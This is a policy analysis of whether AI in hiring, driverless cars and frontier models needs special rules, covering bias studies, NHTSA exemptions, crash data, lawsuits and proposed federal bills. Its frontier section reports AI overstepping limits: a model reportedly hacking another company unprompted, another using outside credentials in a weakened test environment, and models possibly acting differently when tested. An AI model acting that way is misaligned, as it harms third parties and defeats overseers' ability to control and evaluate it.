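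The later experiment, with 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, found a smaller gap of 2.1 percentage points. The ratio of the two callback rates was above 0.9, so the companies as a group would pass the four-fifths comparison, even though the only systematic difference between the applications was the names. About a fifth of the companies accounted for roughly half of the calls that Black applicants lost.

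Researchers can run the same experiment on language models, and the results don't all point one way:

- Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models favored women and marked down Black men. Near a typical cutoff, the researchers estimated, this would change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.
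- David Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified candidates for 70 occupations. They chose the one with a female name 56.9 percent of the time, which makes a ratio of 0.76 for men. Forcing a choice between equals exaggerates small preferences, but the models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt, which no employer would want.
- Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that telling models not to discriminate worked in simple tests and stopped working when the prompt included realistic details about the company. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, in favor of Black and female candidates.

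The human gap of 2.1 points and An's 1 to 3 points are about the same size, but the first measures a phone call and the second a simulated cutoff. These models are also all old by now, and an employer's own system may behave differently. So I don't think the evidence supports presuming that AI is more biased, or exempting it on the ground that it is fairer. It does support testing each system, because software is easier to test and correct than recruiters are.

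Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the final decisions in both groups. The AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, and applicants interviewed by AI reported sex discrimination about half as often. These reports may not match how much discrimination occurred, and the study covered only one kind of job.

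Human oversight is also an unreliable safeguard. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, they followed it up to 90 percent of the time. A law that exempts employers whenever a manager makes the final decision, as New York City's largely does, would not cover most of these choices.

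### Verdicts

| Exception | Difference that matters | Who must prove what | Is liability enough? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief for vendors because customers make the decision | None, since an outside recruiter would be liable | Applicant shows the disparity, then the usual defenses | Only if applicants can get the data | Refuse |
| New York City's published audits | One program can screen for many employers | Employer, every year, but with no pass mark | No, few applicants know about the tool | Redesign, with each employer's own data and a public register |
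| Notice that software screens applicants | Applicants would otherwise assume a person did it | Employer | No, people can't challenge what they don't know about | Keep, and name the vendor in the notice |
| Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI | None for the ban itself | Applicant, with the defenses unclear | It is a form of liability | Keep, but state the defenses and apply the zip-code rule to everyone |
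| California's regulations | Software creates records that a vendor may hold | Same as for human decisions | Mostly, once records exist | Adopt elsewhere |

The most useful addition would be to require any company that screens applicants for many employers, whether with AI or paper tests, to record how many people it assessed and advanced for each employer, by race, sex and age band. It would keep the personal details from hiring managers. Enforcers and claimants could then compare selection rates within each employer without a three-year fight over whether the data exist. Keeping these records would cost a company like Workday little, and the figures would support the company if it is right about its software.

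## Cars: self-certification, exemptions and the missing driver

In the United States, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for vehicles, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them. States license drivers and enforce traffic laws. No federal standard covers how well a car drives itself, because a person did the driving when Congress set up this system in 1966.

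A driverless car can therefore meet every federal standard even if no regulator has tested its driving. Waymo's Jaguars still have steering wheels and pedals, so the company needed no federal permission to run them without a driver. Every state tests human drivers, but only some examine the software that replaces them. California requires companies to get a permit, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict or suspend. Arizona mostly asks a company to certify that its cars can obey the traffic laws.

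### What goes missing with the driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo after an illegal U-turn and let it go because there was no driver to ticket. Texas had already dealt with this by treating the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which it must pass on to the DMV.

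Tickets deter people partly because the points add up, and a Californian who collects four points in a year can lose their license. That rule would make no sense for a fleet. If a company's cars drive 100 million miles a year and break the law once every 20 million miles, they collect five one-point violations and would have to stop driving, although hardly any human driver is that careful. Regulators should count a fleet's violations per mile, so they need to know how many miles it drives.

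The driver's duty of care also disappears when software does the driving. If a human driver runs a red light and hits somebody, the victim can easily show carelessness. If software runs the light, the victim may have to bring a product liability case with expert testimony on the code's design, which is out of proportion to a minor injury such as a broken wrist. The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have proposed holding a "computer driver" to the same standard as a human one and making the manufacturer responsible when it falls short. The victim would then need the same evidence as in a case against a human driver, which would satisfy the same-treatment test.

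Some vehicle standards are written for a person who needs to see the road and reach the brake. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The company originally certified that the vehicle met federal standards, and NHTSA began investigating that claim in 2023. Zoox argued that the agency had recognized that the standards did not require a driver's seat or some of the manual controls. It wanted NHTSA to resolve the ambiguity by reinterpreting the standards, but believed the agency would insist on an exemption.

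In 2025 NHTSA let Zoox demonstrate its robotaxis without charging for rides. According to InsideEVs, the agency also told Zoox to remove its statements that the vehicles complied with all the standards, and 64 exempted vehicles are on public roads. Self-certification had left the basic question of whether a car needs a brake pedal unsettled for more than two years while the vehicles were in use.

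### The exemption procedure

A company that wants to sell rides in such a vehicle needs a different exemption, under a procedure called Part 555. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* explains how it works. Most applicants for driverless cars would rely on the ground that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. They then have to

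- submit a detailed analysis of that claim, including tests in which the vehicle fails the standard
- show that the exemption is in the public interest
- make no more than 2,500 exempted vehicles a year, for at most two years before applying again

NHTSA publishes the application, takes public comments and explains why it granted or refused the exemption. It can add conditions, which apply for the life of each vehicle. It can also end the exemption if the company misled the agency or if the exemption no longer serves the public interest, and anyone may petition it to do so. A company that knowingly submits false information faces criminal penalties.

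This is close to what Step 3 recommends for relief. The company that wants the exception has to prove its case in public, and the cap limits the damage if NHTSA gets the decision wrong. If 2,500 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 125 million miles. The US has about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers covering that distance would be involved in about 1.4 deaths. If the robotaxis were twice as dangerous and NHTSA didn't know it, the mistake would cause about 1.4 extra deaths a year. A bill that the House passed in 2017 would eventually have allowed 100,000 exempted vehicles a year, and at that scale the same mistake would cause about 55 extra deaths a year.

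The procedure has two weaknesses. A company that applies for renewal at least 60 days before its exemption runs out can keep building vehicles until NHTSA decides, so a two-year exemption can last many years if the agency is slow. More importantly, applicants must analyze the vehicle's departures from the standards, such as a missing windshield wiper, but NHTSA only "suggests" that they send evidence about the driving software, including its mileage, its crashes and how it behaves around police and construction.

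### What changed in 2025 and 2026

| Date | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | NHTSA | Promises faster exemption decisions, and gives companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes |
| February 2026 | House subcommittee | Advances the SELF DRIVE Act, mainly on passenger vehicles, by 12 votes to 11 |
| May 2026 | House committee | Advances the BUILD America 250 Act, with rules for driverless trucks and buses, by 62 votes to 2 |
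| July 2026 | NHTSA | Grants Zoox a commercial exemption, and lets companies seek exemptions for vehicles they have already built |

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy justified the faster decisions by saying that critics had "rightly" attacked the old process for taking years, according to NHTSA. Delay costs a company money even if it gets the exemption, so speed is a fair aim. The 2025 change kept the cap and the duty to show equivalent safety.

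NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards, including those on windshield wipers, mirrors and brakes, from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. The conditions are stricter than any NHTSA places on Waymo. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, trained remote staff must be available at all times, and the cars may not operate in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox must report lane departures and traffic citations monthly, and NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger. The remote operators must be in the United States, and Zoox must publish a map of where its cars run (Carscoops, 2026). In return, Zoox may charge for rides and deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Tolomia's (2026) *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*.

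These conditions may not last. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists the standards the agency is rewriting and says that exemptions may then be unnecessary. The agency has already proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Each change is sensible by itself, but once Zoox needs no exemption, it will also avoid the conditions that future exemptions would have carried.

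NHTSA is also working on the first federal standards for how automated cars drive, partly in response to recent mishaps (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The research group it is funding has three years and $5 million. If the old standards change first, there could be several years in which neither an exemption nor a driving standard applies. NHTSA could avoid this by having both changes take effect together.

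**Crash reporting.** Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving or had been shortly before. This extra duty is mild, because California already makes human drivers report any crash that injures someone or does more than $1,000 of damage. Companies no longer have to tell NHTSA about driverless crashes with no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage, an exemption similar to the one human drivers get. The bigger defect is that the order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so nobody can work out a crash rate from it unless the company publishes its mileage, as Waymo does.

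Both House bills center on a "safety case", a document in which the manufacturer presents its evidence that the vehicle is safe. Under the truck bill, the safety case would have to show that the vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. The bill would require an operator on board when a truck carries placarded hazardous materials or a bus carries mainly children, a much narrower requirement than the one Ohrenschall wanted in Nevada. It would also permit cab-mounted warning beacons on commercial vehicles generally, which would give Aurora its relief and let human drivers use the beacons too.

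The bill on passenger vehicles is weaker. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) explains that the safety case would cover topics such as emergency vehicles, school buses and local traffic laws. But the bill would also stop states from banning a vehicle "if the manufacturer develops a safety case", as quoted in Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A company could then override a state's ban with a document it wrote itself, possibly without any regulator's approval. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told the subcommittee that the group had "grave concerns" about this assertion of federal authority (Brooks, 2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Representative Debbie Dingell, a co-sponsor, withdrew her name and voted no, though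 she still expected a bipartisan law. After the Zoox decision, Baker Donelson judged that efforts in Congress had stalled.

### How many miles are enough?

An equal-safety standard is only useful if somebody can tell whether a car meets it. Deaths are the hardest measure because they are rare. If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance that it drives *m* miles without a death is e^(−*rm*). This falls to 5 percent when *rm* is about 3, so a fleet with no deaths needs

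*m* = 3/*r*

miles before we can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below *r*. For 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 3/0.000000011, or about 273 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take about 55 years.

One death in that time would raise the requirement to about 431 million miles, and two deaths to about 572 million. The software need not be at fault. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Excluding such crashes is reasonable only if the figure for human drivers excludes them too. The company will also replace its software many times while the miles accumulate, making the earliest miles weaker evidence about the current car.

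If regulators demanded this much proof before allowing any driverless cars, nobody could supply it, because driverless cars have to drive the miles. Injury crashes can show how safe the cars are much sooner. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, against about 0.7 for its own cars. In 2 million miles, human drivers would have about 7.6 injury crashes. A fleet as good as Waymo's would usually have two or fewer, while a fleet only as good as human drivers would do that well about 2 percent of the time. So 40 cars could produce good evidence in a year.

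A car that prevents many minor injuries may still do worse in the rare situations that kill people. A regulator can therefore accept evidence on injuries for a capped fleet and wait for evidence on deaths before lifting the cap.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has driven by far the most driverless miles in the United States. In November 2026, Fortune reported on the company's analysis of more than 270 million of those miles through June, which found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That works out to about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

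The 1,026 is an estimate, and most of the criticism concerns how Waymo calculates it. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, calls the results promising but cautions that they depend on the method. Waymo uses police crash records from where it operates, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the total to allow for unreported injuries. Federal researchers think the police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 73 percent, which is still large.

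An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found a similar result. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). That is about 64 crashes instead of 203, a reduction of 68 percent, though allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. This is a good reason to require better data, but only a very large error could erase a threefold difference.

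The average also hides differences between cities. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles but only 35 percent in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception. A company's record in one city is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in another, and a state can reasonably ask for local results.

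Crash rates also don't capture some of the problems that bother cities. San Francisco officials have complained to Washington about July 4 traffic jams and malfunctions during a power outage (DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). If an outage makes one Waymo malfunction, it may affect every Waymo in the neighborhood at the same time, whereas most human drivers would still get home. An average crash rate per mile doesn't measure this risk, which comes from one system making many decisions.

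### The freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. The DMV banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the DMV acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo replied that the construction incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

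Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Safety issues had now led it to pause freeway rides in California twice in 2026 (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Carscoops reported at the end of November that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet. In December 2025, Waymo had recalled its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses.

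Waymo's good safety record is compatible with the DMV's ban, which covers only the roads where the problem arose. Most of Waymo's miles come from city streets, and a car that is excellent at avoiding cyclists at 25 miles an hour could still kill a road worker by entering a closed lane at 65.

The same-treatment test supports the DMV's ban, because a state restricts the license of a driver who keeps ignoring road closures without waiting for them to hurt somebody. A permit also adds a burden of proof that the federal system lacks. In a disputed federal recall the government has to prove a defect, but a company that wants its permit back has to satisfy the DMV that the problem is gone. If Congress passed the SELF DRIVE Act as drafted, a court might have to decide whether a freeway restriction is a partial ban on the vehicle, which a state would have no power to impose.

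### When there is still a person at the wheel

Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes, but the driver must pay attention and so still needs a license and owes a duty of care. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, reached for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the blame for a crash on the driver and one-third on Tesla. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed.

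The verdict is good evidence that ordinary liability can reach a carmaker even when a distracted human was plainly at fault, but weaker evidence that liability is enough. The case took six years, and the plaintiffs got important crash data only after an expert they hired recovered it from the car's computer. Few people with ordinary injuries could pay for such a case.

When a car has no driver, a jury can't assign part of the blame to one. The company may owe all the damages if the victim can prove a defect, but otherwise the victim may get nothing, even for a crash that a careless driver would have had to pay for.

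### Britain names the driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorize a car before it may drive itself on the road, and a company called the authorized self-driving entity must take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for speeding or running a red light while the car is driving itself. They still have to take over when the car properly prompts them to, and they remain responsible for things like insurance. If nobody on board can take over, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator has to oversee the trip.

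Regulators can fine a company whose cars break traffic rules, order it to fix them, or withdraw its authorization. The Act makes it a crime to hide or falsify safety information, and senior managers can be liable too. Under an earlier law, from 2018, if an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim, who doesn't have to argue about the software. The insurer then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

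The Act requires safety principles that aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is more demanding than the American bills' comparison with human-driven vehicles, which include those driven by people who are drunk or asleep. About 30 percent of American traffic deaths involve a drunk driver. Excluding those deaths would lower the benchmark from 1.1 to about 0.77 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 390 million miles to show that it met the benchmark.

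A strict benchmark can lead to avoidable deaths by keeping out cars that are better than the average driver but worse than a careful one. But British courts already use the "careful and competent" standard to decide whether a human driver is guilty of careless driving, so the Act holds software to an existing standard. That standard also suits a permit better than an average does, because people must show competence to pass a driving test, whereas the average includes drunk drivers.

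The government plans to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how regulators will use it. Britain also has one national system for vehicles and drivers, whereas the US Congress would have to decide whether driving software counts as a vehicle or a driver before it could copy the Act.

### Verdicts

| Exception | Difference that matters | Who must prove what | Is liability enough? | Verdict |
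|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for cars without manual controls | Nobody on board uses the controls | Maker, in public, for a capped fleet | No, but the cap limits the harm | Keep, and make evidence about the driving compulsory |
| No federal check on the driving of cars that keep a steering wheel | None in its favor, since human drivers need a license | Nobody, except in states with permits | No, deaths take too many miles to show | End it, with a driving standard and a safety case that a regulator reviews |
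| Crash reports for automated cars | The company holds the data and one fault affects every car | Company, after each crash | No, regulators need to see patterns | Keep, and add miles by city and type of road |
| Tickets and restrictions for the company | There is no driver to penalize | Police or the DMV for the violation, company to lift a restriction | No, many violations injure nobody | Adopt, counting violations per mile |
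| Barring state bans once a maker has a safety case | Conflicting state rules on design would be costly | Maker, judging its own case | No, it acts only after a crash | Refuse unless a regulator has approved the safety case |

Waymo could probably pass a federal driving review on city streets today, and the evidence from its first few million miles would have been enough for a capped launch. The review would matter more for later companies. Some of them will have far fewer miles and worse software, but could put a car with a steering wheel on the road under the same federal rules.

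## The most capable general-purpose models

The most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, have thousands of uses, and no American agency is responsible for them as a whole. Cars, by contrast, have a known purpose, and one federal agency writes the standards for all of them. The FDA has authority when somebody builds a model into a medical device, and the EEOC enforces discrimination law when an employer uses one to rank job applicants. But neither agency checks whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

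Supporters of special rules also point to the harms they fear most: mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. Any of these could cost more than a developer could pay, and some could happen before a company sells anything, if thieves copy a model or if it escapes during a test.

Proposals for special rules on the most capable general-purpose models would usually require developers to show how they manage the risk of catastrophe, and would let officials stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone. Under the baseline rules, companies may train and release software without permission and answer for the consequences later.

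### What existing law can reach

Federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon or to knowingly help someone else do so. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, which also vets their staff. These rules cover attackers and laboratories well, but they do not cover a developer whose model answered an anonymous customer's questions, because the developer did not know whom it was helping.

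Computer-crime law has a similar limit. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own in July. An employee who did that could go to prison, but if nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone who had committed the crime, although the other company could still sue.

Nuisance law doesn't depend on intent, and a judge can halt an activity that endangers the public. But judges usually want strong evidence that harm is coming before they stop something that has not yet hurt anyone.

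Existing law works best against people who mean harm, and against harm that has already happened. But it has long required precautions from careful people who run dangerous operations. Nuclear plants need licenses, and chemical plants that store very hazardous substances must give the government a plan for preventing accidents. A similar duty for AI developers passes the same-treatment test if their models are dangerous enough.

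The argument that general-purpose models need their own rules because they have thousands of uses is weaker. Sector regulators can handle most of those uses, which is why Wang and colleagues prefer rules about uses to rules about models. The argument holds only for harms that no sector regulator covers and that depend on what the model can do, whoever sells it.

### A lawsuit to halt development

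In a test of how far existing law goes, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court on November 12, 2026, to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's law against unfair business practices and also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

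Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI
- building artificial general intelligence, or anything beyond it
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
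- releasing models that could slip out of their developers' control

The hacking claim looks strongest, because breaking into computers is already illegal and the plaintiffs can cite incidents. No statute forbids building general intelligence, so the claim about it looks weakest.

The plaintiffs must first show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, California has limited private lawsuits under this law to people who have lost money or property. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court held that an organization can qualify if it had to spend staff time responding to the practice. Swenson reports that the nonprofits say they diverted resources in this way.

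They also quote the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said there is a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such statements make it hard for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen a disaster, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely one is.

A judge might also hesitate to supervise how five companies train their models, and California courts can decline cases that would require them to make complex economic policy. A dismissal on that ground would support the view that existing law can't deal with the danger in time, while a narrow order, such as one against testing hacking agents on systems connected to the internet, would support the view that it can. No defendant had responded in court by mid-November.

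State governments have made similar requests. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion is pending. After it was filed, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The eight states that sued in October want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

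The companies also face legal pressure from the other side. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a customer antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. Two judges hearing these cases could each decide sensibly and still push the same companies in opposite directions, because each has only one harm to consider. Congress can weigh both harms, which is a good argument for legislation even if existing law turns out to cover the danger.

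### Evidence on the feared harms

**Biological weapons.** AI does well on written tests. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists correctly answered 22 percent of the questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent.

Laboratory work has produced a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with only the internet on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent) finished the core tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from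 0.74 to 2.6.

This trial is the better evidence because attackers have to do the laboratory work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but it failed to make effective biological weapons before it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in 1995. But a trial with so few successes could easily miss a moderate effect, and today's models are much more capable than those of mid-2025.

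**Cyberattacks.** In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Cyberattacks can cause large losses without AI. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost about $10 billion by the White House's estimate, ten times the $1 billion that several American laws and bills use to define a catastrophe. It is unclear how much more often AI will make such attacks succeed, since it also helps defenders find and fix flaws.

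Loss of control is a real problem, as the July break-in shows that a model can do serious things nobody told it to do. Developers can measure the problem in tests and greatly reduce it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But these figures come from the company that sells the model, and a model may behave differently in a test than it would with a chance to do lasting damage.

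### Low probabilities and very large stakes

The break-even test from Step 3 shows which rules such evidence can support. Suppose, with invented costs and percentages, that outside audits of all frontier developers would cost $500 million a year and prevent a tenth of catastrophes. Suppose that halting frontier development would cost $300 billion a year and prevent 90 percent of pandemics that killed a million Americans, roughly the toll of Covid-19. At $13 million a life, such a pandemic would cost $13 trillion, and an attack that killed 50 people would cost $650 million.

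| Rule | Disaster | Average harm prevented per disaster | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 50 deaths | $65 million | About eight disasters a year |
| Audits | 1 million deaths | $1.3 trillion | One in 2,600 a year |
| Halt | 1 million deaths | $11.7 trillion | One in 39 a year |

The first row shows that the 50-death threshold in many of these laws and bills can't justify the audits by itself. The case for audits depends on much larger disasters, and supporters should say so. In the second row, audits are worth their cost even if the risk is far too small to measure. A halt is justified only if the risk is at least about 2.6 percent a year, and claiming a risk that high goes much further than claiming that disaster is possible.

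Suppose careful estimates of the pandemic risk run from one in 10,000 to one in 100 a year. The whole range is below the break-even point for a halt, but the break-even point for audits lies within it. Audits and incident reports are still worth trying, because they would help narrow the range and because the harm from a pandemic would be irreversible.

The share of disasters that a rule would prevent is as uncertain as the risk itself. If attackers can download a model that is nearly as good, a rule for a few American companies may only delay them. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny reduction in its probability justifies any rule, but the same arithmetic would justify racing ahead with AI in case it prevents extinction from another cause. Anyone who relies on this argument still has to explain how the disaster would happen, as Step 3 requires.

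### Laws already on the books

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to resemble it, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
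| Who has the main duties | Developers with models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Roughly the same developers | Developers of models that pose systemic risk |
| What they must do | Publish a safety plan and follow it, and report incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety plan and follow it, and report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
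| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Can officials withdraw a model? | No | No | Yes |

The two state laws mainly require companies to keep promises they write themselves. Under SB 53, large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which helps with harms that arise before a model is sold. The law's fines are small for these companies. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Anthropic raised money this year at a valuation of $900 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation is about a ten-thousandth of 1 percent of the company's value.

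Illinois legislators passed their own frontier AI bill, SB 315, and Connecticut now protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Connecticut enforces these protections through its general law on unfair trade practices, so it needed no new enforcement system.

The EU's duties are broader. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that they apply at a lower computing threshold and that the Commission can designate smaller models individually. They also cover risks to society such as large-scale manipulation. This breadth makes the law better at catching an unusual danger but gives developers less warning of what it requires.

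Enforcement has barely begun. Bot Mutiny relays a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organizations, and that legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies. The Act mostly covers models on the European market, so an accident during testing may not be covered. According to EPIC, Florida's case against OpenAI rests on consumer protection, nuisance and negligence law.

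### Rival bills in Congress

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to House committees on July 23. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes its tiers of requirements. All developers above 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model. Those that also had at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and $50 million in revenue would publish a safety plan and pay for an annual audit. Developers with $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also need an outside organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their precautions were adequate.

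The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, even one in internal use, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Similarly, the FAA can already ground a type of aircraft immediately and hear objections afterward.

The wording of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has two weaknesses. First, the bill treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $100 billion in benefits and a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $13 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $13 billion, would pass. But if a $1 billion precaution would halve that risk, saving $6.5 billion on average, the developer should have to take it. Second, officials may raise the computing threshold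 but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

Anthropic has circulated a different draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Under this draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Evaluators would have to warn the department of such a risk within 72 hours, but they would not need a license.

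Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, prefers the FRONTIER Act to Anthropic's draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI predicts that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the easiest audits at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it does to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

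There is a case for involving a judge, because officials could misuse a power to suspend models against a company they dislike. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. But an imminent disaster could happen while a court weighs the evidence. During that time, the model would stay available under Anthropic's draft but could be off the market under the FRONTIER Act, which is the biggest difference between the two bills. A suspension that expires within days unless a judge extends it would protect against both misuse and delay.

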